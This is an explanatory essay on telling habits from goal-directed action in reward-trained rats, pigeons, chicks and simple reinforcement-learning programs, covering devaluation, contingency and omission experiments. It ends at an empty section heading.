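# Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour learned under reward

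## How do reward, goals and learned behaviour differ?

Animals and some computer programs learn from reward, becoming more likely to repeat an action that turns out well. A hungry rat that receives a food pellet each time it presses a lever soon presses quickly and often. A program that earns points for eating dots in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and nothing for wandering about, learns to steer efficiently round the maze. Psychologists call this kind of learning instrumental learning in animals, and computer scientists call it reinforcement learning in programs.

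The natural descriptions, that the rat wants food and the program wants a high score, go beyond the observed behaviour, and each could be wrong. The rat may press because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing, whether or not it still wants the food. The program may steer towards dots while nothing inside it corresponds to a score.

Anyone asking what such a learner is pursuing therefore has to keep apart the reward that trained it, the behaviour it learned and the goal, if any, that guides the behaviour. "Goal" has a working sense here: an outcome that guides an agent's choices, so that the choices change when the value of the outcome changes or when the way to reach it does. (Whether a goal in this sense is a fact about the agent's inner workings or a useful way of describing it is a matter of dispute.)

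### The law of effect

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike set out the principle behind such learning after years of experiments. The best known were on cats. He put a hungry cat in a "puzzle box" with food in view outside. The cat clawed, bit and squeezed at the bars until by chance it hit the loop or button that opened the door. Over repeated trials the time to escape fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

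The law of effect generalises from this. If an animal responds to a situation and satisfaction comes with the response or soon after it, the link between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the response becomes more likely the next time. Discomfort weakens the link. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes the link more, and delay reduces the change. Thorndike expected a cat to learn promptly to turn a button that opened the door one second later, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

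B. F. Skinner later devised a more convenient apparatus, the operant chamber, a box with a lever or key and a dispenser that delivers food or water according to a rule the experimenter chooses. The animal can work uninterrupted for long periods while the experimenter records its rate of pressing. Most of the lever-pressing rats in the psychological literature worked in a box like this.

*Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) still treats the law of effect as foundational, but distinguishes two effects that the word "strengthen" covers. Rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, and it also seems to become less varied, though the evidence for this is weaker.

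The law of effect leaves open what the animal learns. In Thorndike's account, satisfaction strengthens the link between situation and response, but the outcome is not part of what the animal learns, as Blaisdell (2017) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*. The psychologist Eliot Hearst (1999) writes that, on this view, the animals did not come to "expect" anything. Edward Tolman, writing in the 1930s, held instead that animals act because they expect a particular outcome. Tolman and Thorndike could have agreed on how a cat's escape times fell and still disagreed about what the cat had learned.

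### The parts of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning expresses the same idea mathematically. An agent, which learns and decides, interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step it faces a state, which might be a lever in view and an empty stomach for the rat, or the current picture on the screen for the program. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action.

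In the Ms. Pac-Man case, the reward is the change in the score. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that the program receives this number directly through a dedicated input channel, which a human player does not have.

Training usually aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of future rewards, in which later ones commonly count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

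Here γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. A policy with a high return may skip a nearby dot to collect more reward later.

Reinforcement learning researchers often define the agent's goal as maximising expected return. The "reward hypothesis" is the claim that this definition covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. Defining the task this way is harmless, but the claim that a trained agent pursues maximum return needs its own evidence. In the lecture *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins makes the related point that a policy specifies which actions to take in a state but not why, and that an agent merely following a policy cannot tell whether the policy is working.

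### One update, worked through

The smallest possible learner makes the gap visible. Suppose a program faces only one situation, a lever in view, and has two options, to press or not to press. Its policy contains a single adjustable number, θ, which fixes the probability of pressing:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the program presses half the time. As θ grows, p approaches 1.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of learning rules that covers this case, early members of what researchers now call policy-gradient methods. After a press, the simplest rule is:

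change in θ = α × r × (1 − p)

The learning rate α scales the steps, and r is the reward. The factor (1 − p) is the slope of the logarithm of p with respect to θ, and it shrinks the steps as pressing becomes nearly certain. When the program does not press, the factor is −p, and θ does not change if the reward is zero.

Let θ start at 0, so that p = 0.5, and let α = 1. The program presses and receives r = 1. θ rises by 0.5, and p rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. A second rewarded press raises p to about 0.71 and a third to about 0.76. Each rewarded press makes another press more likely, as the law of effect states.

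Besides imitating the law, the rule tends to increase the reward the program collects. The program presses with probability p, and each press moves θ by αr(1 − p), so the average step is αrp(1 − p). The expected reward per trial is p × r, and its slope with respect to θ is rp(1 − p). The average step is therefore α times this slope, so on average θ moves in the direction that increases expected reward. Williams proved the corresponding result for whole networks of such units. The rule does this without calculating the slope or even storing the information needed to calculate it.

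When training ends, the program contains one number, θ, which is larger than before. The reward affected θ only by scaling each update, so the policy need not represent the reward. If the designer had given r = 1 for water, or for points in a game, θ would be exactly the same. If the designer switches off learning after the third press and disconnects the reward, the program will keep pressing 76% of the time indefinitely.

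The one-number policy shows only that an agent need not represent reward to perform well under a reward rule, so good performance alone is not evidence that the agent represents reward at all. A large network with memory and rich inputs might come to represent many things, including the process that computes its reward, and researchers still debate whether trained agents come to pursue reward.

### The pellet, the signal and the designer's number

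In everyday speech, "reward" means the food pellet, and many psychologists use the word the same way. It helps to call the pellet an outcome, an event that the rat's press brings about. When the rat eats the pellet, its brain computes the reward, a signal that strengthens the behaviour that came before. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) make the same distinction in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that what reinforcement-learning researchers call rewards would be better called reward signals, and that the sources of all an animal's reward signals lie inside the animal. Treating the reward as a single number is a simplification for brains, which probably have no one master signal. In a machine, the reward is the number that the designer's procedure returns and passes to the learning rule. Eating a dot, for example, is an outcome, and the points the procedure then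 returns are the reward.

The same outcome can bring different rewards even when nothing in the outside world changes. Juechems and Summerfield discuss models in which the body has target levels of food, water and so on, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it brings the body closer to those targets. Suppose an animal is one unit short of food and three units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the target is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces the distance to 2.24, giving a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, giving a reward of 0.16. Once the animal has drunk three units of water, a fourth takes it past the target and, if excess counts as badly as shortage, gives a reward of about −0.41. Laboratory routine tends to hide this dependence on the body's state, since researchers typically end the session when a monkey working for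 liquid is no longer thirsty enough to continue.

A designer can read the rule that turns outcomes into rewards for an artificial agent, but nobody can read such a rule for a rat. Juechems and Summerfield describe a "reward paradox": in reinforcement learning theory, the environment gives the agent a reward, yet nothing in a natural environment supplies rewards as a score counter does in a game. An animal gets sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself.

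A common reply is that evolution supplied the rule. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated this in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it during its lifetime. Age and energy level govern birth and death, which should favour reward functions that help the population grow. Watkins questions whether it is plausible that animals have an innate reward function at all.

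Even if evolution did produce the rule, an observer could not infer it from what is good for the animal. Thorndike pointed out that overeating and drunkenness satisfy people but harm them, and that the only precise way to find out what satisfies an animal is to watch it. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, that monkeys press a bar to look out of a window, and that Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. A list of rewards limited to food, water, sex and relief from pain would not explain any of this behaviour.

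Identifying rewards from an animal's behaviour risks circularity. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, addressed the complaint that the law, without any reference to pleasure, reduces to the truism that the results of a response somehow affect later responses. An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by establishing that pellets strengthen lever pressing and then predicting that they will also strengthen chain pulling, a prediction that could be false. If it holds, the experimenter has learned something about what the rat's brain treats as rewarding, but not whether the rat pulls the chain in order to get a pellet.

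### Four explanations of one press

Take the trained rat again, hungry and facing the lever. It presses. There are at least four explanations.

The lever press may be a habit, meaning that past reward has linked pressing to the sight of the lever, so that seeing the lever now triggers a press. The program with one number is a pure case of such a habit.

The rat may instead press because it has learned that pressing produces pellets and it currently wants pellets. The pellet is the rat's goal, in the working sense, only if this explanation is correct.

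A less obvious possibility is that the rat is responding to the lever as a signal for food. The lever has regularly come before food, and animals often approach and handle things that predict food, which psychologists call a Pavlovian response. A rat that paws and gnaws at a lever will push it down whether or not pushing it brings food.

Lastly, the rat may be pursuing the reward signal itself, an event in its own brain, with the pellet only as a means to it. Singh and colleagues note that animals with no unmet bodily need will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain. But this finding is also compatible with habit. If the current directly triggers the process that strengthens behaviour, the animal will come to press the lever more even if it has no representation of the signal.

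Blaisdell describes a scheme that fits the first three explanations. Learning can link the situation to the response, the response to the outcome, or the situation to the outcome, and contemporary theorists allow that one animal may form all three links. So the explanations are alternatives for any particular press, but the same rat may press out of habit on one occasion and for food on another. Similarly, the program may map patterns on the screen straight to moves, steer towards dots, drift towards shapes that have usually appeared near dots, or act on some internal model of how its score is computed.

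These differences do not show during training. A rat with a habit of pressing presses because the lever is present. A hungry rat that wants food presses because pressing yields pellets. A rat drawn to cues that predict pellets handles the lever and pushes it down. A rat that seeks the reward signal presses because eating a pellet produces that signal. All four explanations predict that a hungry rat will press the lever, eat, and press more readily the next time, so observing more presses does not help distinguish them. The lever, the pellet and the reward signal always occur together in training. To find out which of them the rat's pressing depends on, an experimenter has to separate them, for instance by making the pellets repellent after training and then giving the rat back its lever.

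## Does a rat press a lever because it wants the food?

Anyone who says that a rat presses a lever because it wants the food assumes that the rat desires the food and believes pressing will produce it. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these assumptions into criteria in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they restated their position that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the action comes from a belief and a desire interacting rationally.

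The belief is that the response causes access to the outcome, and the desire must be for that same outcome. A rat that wants pellets but has never connected them with the lever has no reason to press, and neither does a rat that knows what the lever does but finds pellets disgusting. An experimenter can therefore lower the food's value to the rat, or arrange that pressing no longer affects whether food arrives, while keeping the other fixed. If the rat presses for the food, pressing should fall in both cases. A goal, in the working sense, has to respond to these same two changes.

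Heyes and Dickinson use criteria that may seem demanding for a rat and a lever because, they argue, evolution has fitted animals' behaviour to their natural surroundings, where it will look rational even with no belief behind it. People are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants. Behaviour that rests on a belief can be distinguished from behaviour that doesn't only in situations where the usual relation between behaviour and result no longer holds. Heyes and Dickinson claim that their criteria are useful in practice, not that they are logically conclusive. When behaviour fails to change, it may not rest on a belief and a desire, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

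### Making the food repellent

Blaisdell describes an early experiment on what animals expect, published by Tolman and Honzik in 1930. Rats wandered for ten trials through a maze of 15 linked T-junctions with no food at the end. They found food there on the eleventh trial, and on the twelfth they made far fewer wrong turns, as if they had already known the route and now had a reason to use it. But the rats found the food in the maze itself, so it might have strengthened the correct turns directly, as Thorndike described. A better test would change the value of an outcome without letting the animal experience the action and the changed outcome together.

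Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats in two experiments. They trained the rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second.

Adams and Dickinson then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. Blaisdell describes the method as pairing the food with a mild toxin that upsets the stomach, which makes rats very reluctant to eat it. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the control group to the free food. Finally, the rats got the lever back in an extinction test, in which pressing produced nothing. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

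Each part of the procedure rules out a different explanation. The rats became ill away from the lever, so no rat ever pressed it and then felt sick. A rat pressing purely out of habit would therefore press as readily as before, because the pellets strengthened the habit while they were still good, and what happened to them later, somewhere else, would not weaken it. Similarly, if the designer of the one-number program made pellets worth −1 after training, the program would keep pressing as readily as before until a press brought the negative reward.

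The extinction test is necessary for the same reason. If the lever had delivered the now repellent food, each press would have had a bad result, and even a rat pressing out of habit would soon have slowed down. Because all rats press less and less when no food comes, a decline alone would mean little, and the evidence is the difference between the groups.

Rats that have been ill might also press less because they feel weak, have gone off food in general, or dislike the place where they ate it. The control group accounts for these possibilities because its rats had also been ill and had an aversion to a food from the same training. The alternation in the second experiment made the comparison closer, since both foods were then part of the same sessions. Adams and Dickinson also checked whether the control rats' aversion was weaker. Further tests, in which the rats relearned to press for food,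 confirmed that the two aversions were similarly strong.

Later laboratories have varied the procedure. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a version in which control rats receive the same pellets and toxin but on different days, so they form no aversion. Other laboratories skip the toxin and let the animal eat its fill. For *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers gave mice 45 minutes with a flavoured drink before the test. The drink was the flavour they had worked for on one day and a different flavour on another, so each mouse served as its own control. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavour the lever had delivered.

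### Two actions and two foods

With a single lever, an experimenter can see that a rat presses less, but not how specific its knowledge is. In a 1985 experiment that Blaisdell recounts, Colwill and Rescorla trained each rat to perform two actions that earned different foods. For example, pressing a lever earned a sugar solution and pulling a chain earned food pellets. After training, they paired one of the foods with a mild toxin and let the rats choose between the two actions. The rats cut back on the action that had earned the food paired with the toxin, but not on the other.

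To choose as they did, the rats must have learned which food went with which action. Weakness, a loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber would have reduced both actions. If the rats had learned only that pressing and pulling both lead to something good, they would also have done less of both, because they could not have told which one to give up.

Balleine and Dickinson found the same selectivity in 1998 with two levers and two versions of a carbohydrate solution, one salty and one lemon-flavoured. After feeding freely on one flavour for an hour, the rats pressed the lever that had earned it less than the other lever. The two solutions differed only in flavour, so a general loss of hunger should have reduced pressing on both levers equally. Rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* showed the same effect whether or not they had a history of cocaine.

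The design does not fully rule out the Pavlovian explanation. A lever and a chain are different objects, and each may have become a signal for its own food. A rat that no longer wants pellets might then find the chain less attractive, even if it doesn't know that pulling the chain produces them. Left and right levers have the same problem. A single object that the rat can move in two directions, with a different food for each, would avoid this problem because the same object would signal both foods.

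### Food that arrives anyway

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food. To test the rat's belief that pressing produces food, experimenters usually degrade the contingency between pressing and food. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) outline the typical experiment in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. An animal first learns to press for a food pellet. The experimenter then presents the same food independently of pressing, and the animal becomes less likely to press.

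Contingency has a simple measure:

contingency = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a session is divided into seconds, and a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in a second with a press and never in a second without a press. The contingency, which is the difference between these two probabilities, is 0.05. If the experimenter then adds free pellets, also with probability 0.05, in the seconds without a press, the contingency drops to zero. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, and they taste the same. A learning process that registered only what follows a press would therefore be unaffected, but a rat that presses to get pellets would have reason to stop, because it would get as many without pressing.

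*The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* examines how normal and brain-damaged rats respond to such a change. By the end of training, every group was pressing about 13 to 16 times a minute, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then made pressing have no effect on the food for some rats and prevent food from arriving for others. Normal rats gradually gave up pressing in both cases. Rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, cut back when pressing prevented food from arriving, but kept pressing at a high rate when it made no difference. They were therefore able to stop pressing, but they seem to have lost sensitivity to the fact that it had become pointless. Their earlier pressing had shown no sign of this.

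Free food could reduce pressing even if the rat's belief about the lever hasn't changed. It fills the animal up, and it may strengthen whatever the rat is doing when the food arrives, such as sniffing at the food cup, which then leaves less time for pressing. Using two actions and two foods again helps separate these explanations. Suppose a lever earns pellets, a chain earns sugar solution, and the experimenter gives away only pellets. A full or distracted rat should do less of both actions, while a rat that keeps track of what each action brings should press the lever less but keep pulling the chain, since it still has to work for the sugar.

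### The presses that remain

Dickinson reviewed the devaluation work in 1985 and concluded that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological model", meaning that knowledge of the relation between the action and the goal seems to control lever pressing. However, in his own data, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less but did not stop.

The lecture notes *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* point out that if the pressing were entirely goal-directed, a rat that found the food repellent should not press at all, and if it were entirely habitual, the aversion should have made no difference. Dickinson's answer, which the notes quote from a 2016 chapter, was that the leftover pressing seemed "impervious to outcome devaluation" and was probably habitual, built up as Thorndike's law of effect describes. On this view, a goal-directed process and a habitual one both contribute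 to the pressing, and devaluation removes only the goal-directed contribution.

Dickinson called this a speculation, and the leftover presses could have other sources, such as an incomplete aversion. The idea is more convincing because the insensitive share of presses can grow until it includes all of them. According to Bouton, common procedures in which the lever is always available can produce habit after about 360 pairings of the response with food. Rats trained for that long keep pressing at the same rate as controls after acquiring the aversion, even though they would refuse the pellet if it were offered.

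It would be natural to conclude that repetition turns actions into habits, as people assume about their own routines. Repetition does matter, but the number of repetitions is a poor guide. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone and found them still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings, nearly three times the number that was enough elsewhere. For *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, researchers tested rats at four stages of training. Pressing was insensitive to devaluation after 2 sessions and after 8, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. Insensitivity at the start can hardly be a habit worn in by long practice. (In people the effect of repetition has been harder still to produce, with several well-known failures.)

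### Ratio and interval schedules

Dickinson had already argued in 1985 that the cause was the schedule, the rule that decides when a press brings food, rather than the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. With a random ratio of 20, each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, food depends on time. With a random interval of 60 seconds, a pellet becomes available after a delay that averages a minute, and the next press collects it.

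On the ratio schedule, the number of pellets per minute is just the number of presses per minute, b, divided by 20. On the interval schedule the rat waits one minute on average for a pellet to become available and then, if its presses are spread out at random, another 1/b minutes until it happens to press:

pellets per minute = 1 / (1 + 1/b)

A rat that speeds up from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its food on the ratio schedule, from 0.5 pellets a minute to 1. On the interval schedule, the same increase in pressing raises its food by only about 5%, from 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95. Pressing causes the food on both schedules, and a rat that never pressed would get none. But a rat that already presses at a fair pace on the interval schedule would notice hardly any connection between how fast it presses and how much it eats.

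According to the rate-correlation account, goal-directed control depends on the rat experiencing its food rate rise and fall with its press rate. While it has this experience, it still knows that pressing produces food. As the experience fades, the rat loses that knowledge and presses out of habit. This would explain why long training can have the same effect as an interval schedule. A well-practised rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it no longer has any variation to learn from. Dickinson noted that even brief training favours habit if the schedule makes the correlation low.

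The prediction for schedules has held up in several experiments. Reed, in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, cites Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) and Pérez and colleagues (2019), who found that devaluation reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training. An experiment on children, summarised in the lecture notes *Training Effects*, also fits. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) taught three- and four-year-olds two actions, each of which played a different video clip. Some children always had both actions available, and others had only one at a time. The researchers then showed the children one clip until they were tired of it. The children who had trained with a choice now preferred the action for the other clip, while the second group performed both actions equally. Dickinson's explanation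 was that the second group had come to respond at a high, constant rate, so they no longer experienced that nothing happened when they didn't respond.

Random interval and random ratio schedules are hard to compare because they also differ in how much food they deliver. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, mice that had moved up to a random interval of 60 seconds pressed 3.4 times a minute and earned 0.67 rewards a minute, or about 5 presses per reward. Mice on a random ratio of 20 pressed 2.2 times a minute and earned 0.12 rewards a minute, or about 18 presses per reward. Any difference between such groups might come from the correlation between pressing and reward, or from the interval group getting more than five times as much food.

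Careful experiments therefore match the amounts. Rats then usually press faster on ratio schedules. An interval schedule strengthens pausing, because after a pause the next press is more likely to earn a pellet. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than that the rats have grasped that faster pressing earns more food. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) compared ratio training with a modified interval schedule that removes this advantage of pausing. By the end of the first phase, the two groups pressed at similar rates. So the speed of pressing cannot replace a devaluation test.

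### Evidence against the rate-correlation account

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) reject the account in the title of their paper, *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. Their rats remained sensitive to devaluation on interval schedules that delivered food at a high rate, and Reed takes the result to mean that a weak correlation is unlikely to be the only cause of habit. A defender might reply that pressing faster increases the food rate more when the interval is short. If the interval averages 15 seconds instead of 60, going from 10 to 20 presses a minute produces 17% more food, though this is still far below the 100% increase on a ratio schedule.

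The number of presses per reward cannot fully explain habit formation either. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele and colleagues required five presses for each delivery of sugar solution, whether the lever was always in the chamber or was inserted at the start of each trial and withdrawn after the fifth press. When the lever was always present, rats were sensitive to devaluation at every test, after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. When it was inserted and withdrawn, rats rapidly formed a habit.

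Bouton proposes instead that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is fully predictable, and that behaviour without attention becomes habit. His laboratory tested this with the 30-second tone. Some rats could earn at least one pellet by pressing in every tone, while others could do so in only a random half of the tones, with the total number of pellets held equal. The rats with a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while the others remained goal-directed. Both groups pressed mostly during the tone and earned pellets only then, so both experienced a strong relation between pressing and food across the session. On a simple rate-correlation account, neither should have formed a habit easily. Six-second tones gave the same result. When the signal was lever insertion, however, rats formed habits whether food was certain or not, and Bouton says that his group does not fully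 understand why.

Other results are hard for any account to explain. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, researchers trained rats with several outcomes and schedules in the same sessions. The rats remained goal-directed after long training, even on a lean interval schedule averaging 90 seconds. But in one experiment they kept up more pressing after devaluation on a rich 15-second schedule than on the lean one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that plentiful food protects goal-directed control. The researchers suspect that variety in training helped keep the rats goal-directed. Yet the rats in *Stimulus control of habits* became insensitive to devaluation even though they had learned to press two levers, each with its own signal.

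Some of the best recent support for the correlation comes from people. Reed had students invest in imaginary countries by pressing a key, then told them that one country's currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value. In two of the experiments, the students cut their investments in that currency only if returns had closely followed their rate of pressing and their pressing had varied enough for them to notice the link. Reed also found that only presses made in quick succession fell, while the first press after a pause hardly changed. He suggests that starting a burst is a habit and continuing it is goal-directed, which would mean that the two kinds of control can alternate within seconds.

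Together, the experiments support a modest version of Dickinson's claim. Interval schedules and long, monotonous training tend to produce habits, and a weak link between effort and food may be one reason, though not the only one. No single measure of training yet predicts which rats will stop pressing when the food loses its value.

### What a drop in pressing establishes

A rat that presses less in the extinction test has combined its knowledge that pressing produces this food with its separately learned disgust for the food. It had never been sick after pressing, or received a pellet that already disgusted it by pressing. A stored link between the lever and pressing, however strong, could not produce that result. If the rat also stops pressing when the food comes whether or not it presses, its behaviour meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, and the pellet counts as a goal in the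 working sense.

The result is not evidence about whether the rat consciously longs for pellets, and it doesn't show that the pellet is what the rat ultimately wants. A rat that pursued the reward signal in its own brain, with food only as a means to it, would also stop pressing once the food no longer produced the signal. A difference between the averages of two groups shows that the value of the food influenced pressing, but not that it governed every press or every rat. Finding no difference is weaker evidence still, because a rat may, for instance, have to taste a food in its new condition before its desire for the food changes.

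Dickinson wrote that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on the training behind it. Bouton's rats illustrate this. Two of them might press the same lever during the same tone and have earned the same number of pellets, though one could earn food in every tone and the other in only half of them. If both are then given an aversion to the pellets, the first is likely to keep pressing and the second to slow down, because they learned different things from similar work. Bouton reports that a habitual press can become dependent on the pellet's value again if the rat is moved to a different chamber or given unexpected food.

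## When do tests of an animal's goals give the wrong answer?

A hungry chick running towards a bowl of food looks purposeful. If it runs because it believes that running will bring it to the food, it should stop when running only drives the food away. Some animals fail this kind of test because their behaviour never depended on such a belief. But an animal can also fail a test for a goal it does have, because the experimenter misjudged what it wanted or knew.

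### Chicks that chase their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 chicks, a few days old, in a long narrow alley. He taught them to eat from a cup there, then set up photocells that tracked each chick's shadow and a motor that moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved half as far as the chick did for 20 control chicks, and twice as far for the 20 experimental chicks.

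Suppose the cup starts 7.6 cm away, the shortest distance Hershberger used. If an experimental chick walks 5 cm towards the cup, the cup moves 10 cm in the same direction, and the gap grows to 12.6 cm. If the chick walks 5 cm away from the cup, the cup follows it for 10 cm, and the gap shrinks to 2.6 cm. The chick could therefore reach the food only by walking away from it, while a control chick just had to walk further than usual.

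Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each. The control chicks succeeded on 94% of trials when the walls and landmarks moved along with the cup, and on 99% when the cup moved alone. The experimental chicks succeeded on 22% and 35%. As soon as Hershberger switched the apparatus off, they reached the cup on at least 97% of trials, so their earlier failures weren't due to weakness or a lack of interest in the food.

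Practice did not reliably help. The experimental chicks for which only the cup moved all improved at first. They learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. Then they all got worse. They began to turn towards the cup too early, chased it away, and ended up running in circles after it.

Chick No. 3, whose whole surroundings moved, did much better than the other chicks, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped along the alley until the tape was in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. It had found a way to avoid looking at the cup, but it never learned to walk away from a cup it could see.

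Hershberger held that the chick intends to see the cup grow larger, and that its legs automatically make the movements that normally have this effect. On this view, the chick chooses what to approach but does not control how. Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion concerns how it approaches. After a hundred trials in which approaching drove the food away, most of the chicks still approached it, so their approach does not seem to depend on a belief about what it achieves.

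### Pecking that cancels the food

The moving cup is a natural-looking version of an omission schedule, in which a response cancels or delays food that would otherwise have come. In the simpler, standard version, a light or shape comes on before each delivery of food, and a pigeon soon starts pecking at it, although pecking has no effect on the food. The experimenter then changes the rule so that any peck at the signal cancels the food on that trial.

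Heyes and Dickinson published one pigeon's record over 40 such trials. At first the bird pecked on every trial, so it got no food. Because the signal no longer came before food, it lost its attraction and the bird stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so the signal regained its attraction and the bird resumed pecking, which cancelled the food once more. The record contains two full cycles, and Heyes and Dickinson write that the cycle will often continue indefinitely.

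A simple model shows why a Pavlovian response would not die out under this rule. Let V, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength with which the signal predicts food, and suppose the pigeon pecks with probability V. After food, V rises by a fraction a of its distance from 1. After no food, V falls by the same fraction of its current value. The pigeon pecks and loses the food with probability V, and holds off and gets the food with probability 1 − V, so the average change per trial is:

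a(1 − V)² − aV² = a(1 − 2V)

When V is below 0.5, the pigeon pecks on fewer than half the trials, and the food it then receives pushes the pecking back up. The model does not represent the effects of pecking. A real pigeon's rate of pecking varies more than this simple rule predicts.

The Pavlovian explanation of the rat's lever press fits the pigeon best. A pigeon that pecked in order to get food would stop for good once it had learned the new rule. A pecking habit built up by reward should also fade, because food now comes only when the bird does something else, and the law of effect predicts that this other behaviour will grow stronger.

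Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with Skinner, met a similar problem when they trained animals for advertisements and shows. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes their failures. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", giving them food after every few coins. The pigs learned quickly and at first worked eagerly. Over the following weeks they slowed down, dropping the coins, pushing them with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually they were getting too little food, and making them hungrier did not help. A raccoon that had learned to put coins in a box began rubbing two coins together and dipping them into the box without letting go, much as raccoons handle food in the wild.

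The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", meaning that a learned response drifts towards the species' instinctive ways of getting food. The coins had come to precede food, and the animals began treating them like food. A loss of interest in the food doesn't easily explain the drift, because hungrier pigs did it too. Researchers have long disputed how much such predispositions limit what animals can learn, and Timberlake (2001) described the dispute as "still simmering".

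### Allen and Bekoff's objection

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff denied that failures like these rule out an explanation by belief and desire. They argued first that nobody can test a belief in isolation. An experimenter who predicts what a chick will do has to assume something about what it perceives and what else it wants and believes. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions might be wrong.

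Allen and Bekoff applied this to Hershberger's chicks, which reached the food on about 30% of trials. They suggested that this success rate might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl leads to food. Similarly, a person who gets through to a busy office on one call in three has good reason to keep calling.

They also questioned whether a belief has to show itself in rational action. An animal might have a mental image of a predator, or a bee might have a map of its surroundings, and act differently because of it without reasoning from it to a sensible action. The response could then fail Heyes and Dickinson's criteria and still be a sign of a mental state with content.

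Heyes and Dickinson had already granted that no single test is decisive. They answered the argument about the 30% by saying that it matters when the successes happen. The pigeon gets food only on trials when it does not peck, so the probability of food is 0 after a peck and 1 without one, which gives a contingency of −1. No amount of food earned this way could support a belief that pecking produces food. They called the pattern irrational because the food the pigeon gets by holding back makes it start pecking again.

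This reply works better for the pigeon than for the chicks, whose successes were less clearly tied to a single response. Still, Hershberger's finding that the chicks improved and then got worse looks similar. They had found a way to get the food, but getting the food did not make them keep using that method.

When discussing mental images and maps, Heyes and Dickinson considered responses that are caused by a state with content but aren't rationally related to that content. They asked how anyone could distinguish these from responses caused by a state with no content. If no one can, such responses can't serve as evidence of belief.

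Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, thinks it is a mistake to insist on defining mental content before doing the experiments, because experiments should be allowed to reshape the concepts. He draws a comparison with the history of chemistry. People picked out gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atomic structure, and a strict definition in those terms would have prejudged what gold was. A critic can always rescue an explanation by attributing more beliefs to the animal, but Allen answers that evidence about what the animal can perceive and learn limits which beliefs are plausible.

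The dispute leaves us without a good way to explain the pigeon's pecking by a belief about pecking. The pigeon could still have goals. The same bird might choose sensibly between two levers that bring different foods, and its pecking at a light wouldn't be evidence for or against its having goals.

### Why omission tests discriminate poorly

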